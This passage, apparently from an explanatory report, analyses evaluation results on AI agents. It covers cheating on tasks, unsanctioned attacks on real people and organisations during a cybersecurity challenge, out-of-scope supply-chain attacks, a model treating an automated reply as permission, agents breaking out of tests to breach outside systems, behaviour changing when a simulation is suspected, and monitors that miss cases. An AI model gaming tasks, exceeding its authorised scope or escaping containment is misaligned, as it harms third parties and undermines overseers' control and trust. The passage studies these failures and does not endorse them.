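| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could produce gaps of two or three points. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods substantially affect the behaviour. The rates are lower bounds, because an AI monitor reviewed the runs and probably missed some cases. The rates also count attempts, so they don't show what share of successful runs involved cheating. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

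The worst cases can be serious even when agents rarely cheat. In late July, AISI ran 122 attempts at a hard cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The most serious attempt failed because a human reviewer caught it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

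The 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material left by an earlier one, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents open internet access. It says these conditions don't match how the public uses these models. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outside targets alone, and it doesn't know how far the agents believed that the people involved were real.

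In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked targets outside the scope of the test more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. All the attacks were simulated, and the filters were off again. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

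Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission kept rates low in OpenHands, and it keeps the cautious imitator in Cohen and colleagues' proposal safe, but it only works if somebody gives a real answer.

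Astra, the newer model, was more than four times as likely to attack as GPT-5.6 Sol in one test, but OpenAI found that it broke security and safety rules less often than Sol across OpenAI's own alignment tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security vendor Socket, quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

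Both results could be correct. A completed attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of Astra's higher rate may come from attempts that would have failed if Sol had made them. Training may also have taught Astra to respect limits in situations like the ones OpenAI tested and less so in others, which is the failure that Cohen and colleagues predicted for events outside the records. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. AISI also cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

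GPT-5.6 Sol appears in all of these tests, and its rates show how little a single number means.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that had tripped weaker agents | Finished the task and did the harm | 51% |
| OpenAI's test of authorised targets | Went beyond the target | 48% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Attempted a forbidden shortcut | 12.6% |
| AISI's simulation | Completed an out-of-scope attack | 6.3% |
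| AISI's challenge with internet access | Took unsanctioned action on real targets | 3% |

Much of the variation in rates comes from differences in what each test counted. A result of one run in 35 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 15%. More serious behaviour tends to occur at lower rates, though the two highest rates come from tests designed to provoke or detect one particular fault.

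### What the rates show about ambition and capability

Some evidence suggests that agents misbehave more when ordinary methods fail. Averaged over the models in *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents resubmit after a failed attempt raised honest success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), agents trained to be helpful drift into unguided exploration, including harmful actions, when errors in their environment block the usual route. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. In some runs of its July challenge, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

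Agents do local damage even without such pressure. The agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* found their tasks easy, solving 95% of them, but most of their successes still did harm. The distinction between wrecking something and gaining power therefore seems to hold in practice, with agents doing careless damage on easy tasks and making unsanctioned attacks on hard ones. This pattern may partly reflect what researchers chose to test. The tests with easy tasks checked for damage such as lost files, while the tests with hard tasks came from cybersecurity, where agents are supposed to break into systems and go wrong only in their choice of target. Nobody has counted unsanctioned attacks across a large sample of simple tasks such as ordering paperclips.

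The evidence on whether more capable agents do less harm is mixed. AISI's July figures show no trend, but its September figures rise steeply from one OpenAI model to the next. On the coding traps, the newer model from each company did harm less often. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 51%, against 54% for GPT-5.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 5's was 56%, against 72% for Opus 4.8. With 150 tasks, the gap between the OpenAI models could easily be chance, but the gap between the Anthropic models probably isn't. Every agent in that comparison was more capable than the ones that had helped select the traps, so greater capability wasn't enough for them to avoid harm reliably.

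None of this directly tests the claim that danger depends on capability relative to the task. A direct test would give several models the same tasks at several levels of difficulty, with the same prompt, tools and filters, and also record how often honest routes succeed. Even then, a later model may differ in its habits as well as its abilities, because companies change their training between models. Training could also make destructive routes more common as models improve. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that benchmarks which score only completion give agents an incentive to bypass safety constraints whenever that is more efficient. If developers train on such scores, this is the mechanism behind Turner's weaker conjecture that training for success favours dangerous plans.

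The serious incidents also have in common that the agents had unusual freedom, and often no filters. Besides its own case, AISI points to recent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Help Net Security lists several from 2026. In July, agents broke out of an internal OpenAI test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. The agents' behaviour is therefore better evidence of what agents will do when nothing stops them than of how products behave in ordinary use.

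Anthropic has looked for similar cases on a much larger scale by scanning its records for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins, although it relies on one Claude model to recognise the misbehaviour of others. Because the scan only selected transcripts with signs of internet access, it provides little evidence about agents that stayed offline and did something like delete the only copy of somebody's accounts.
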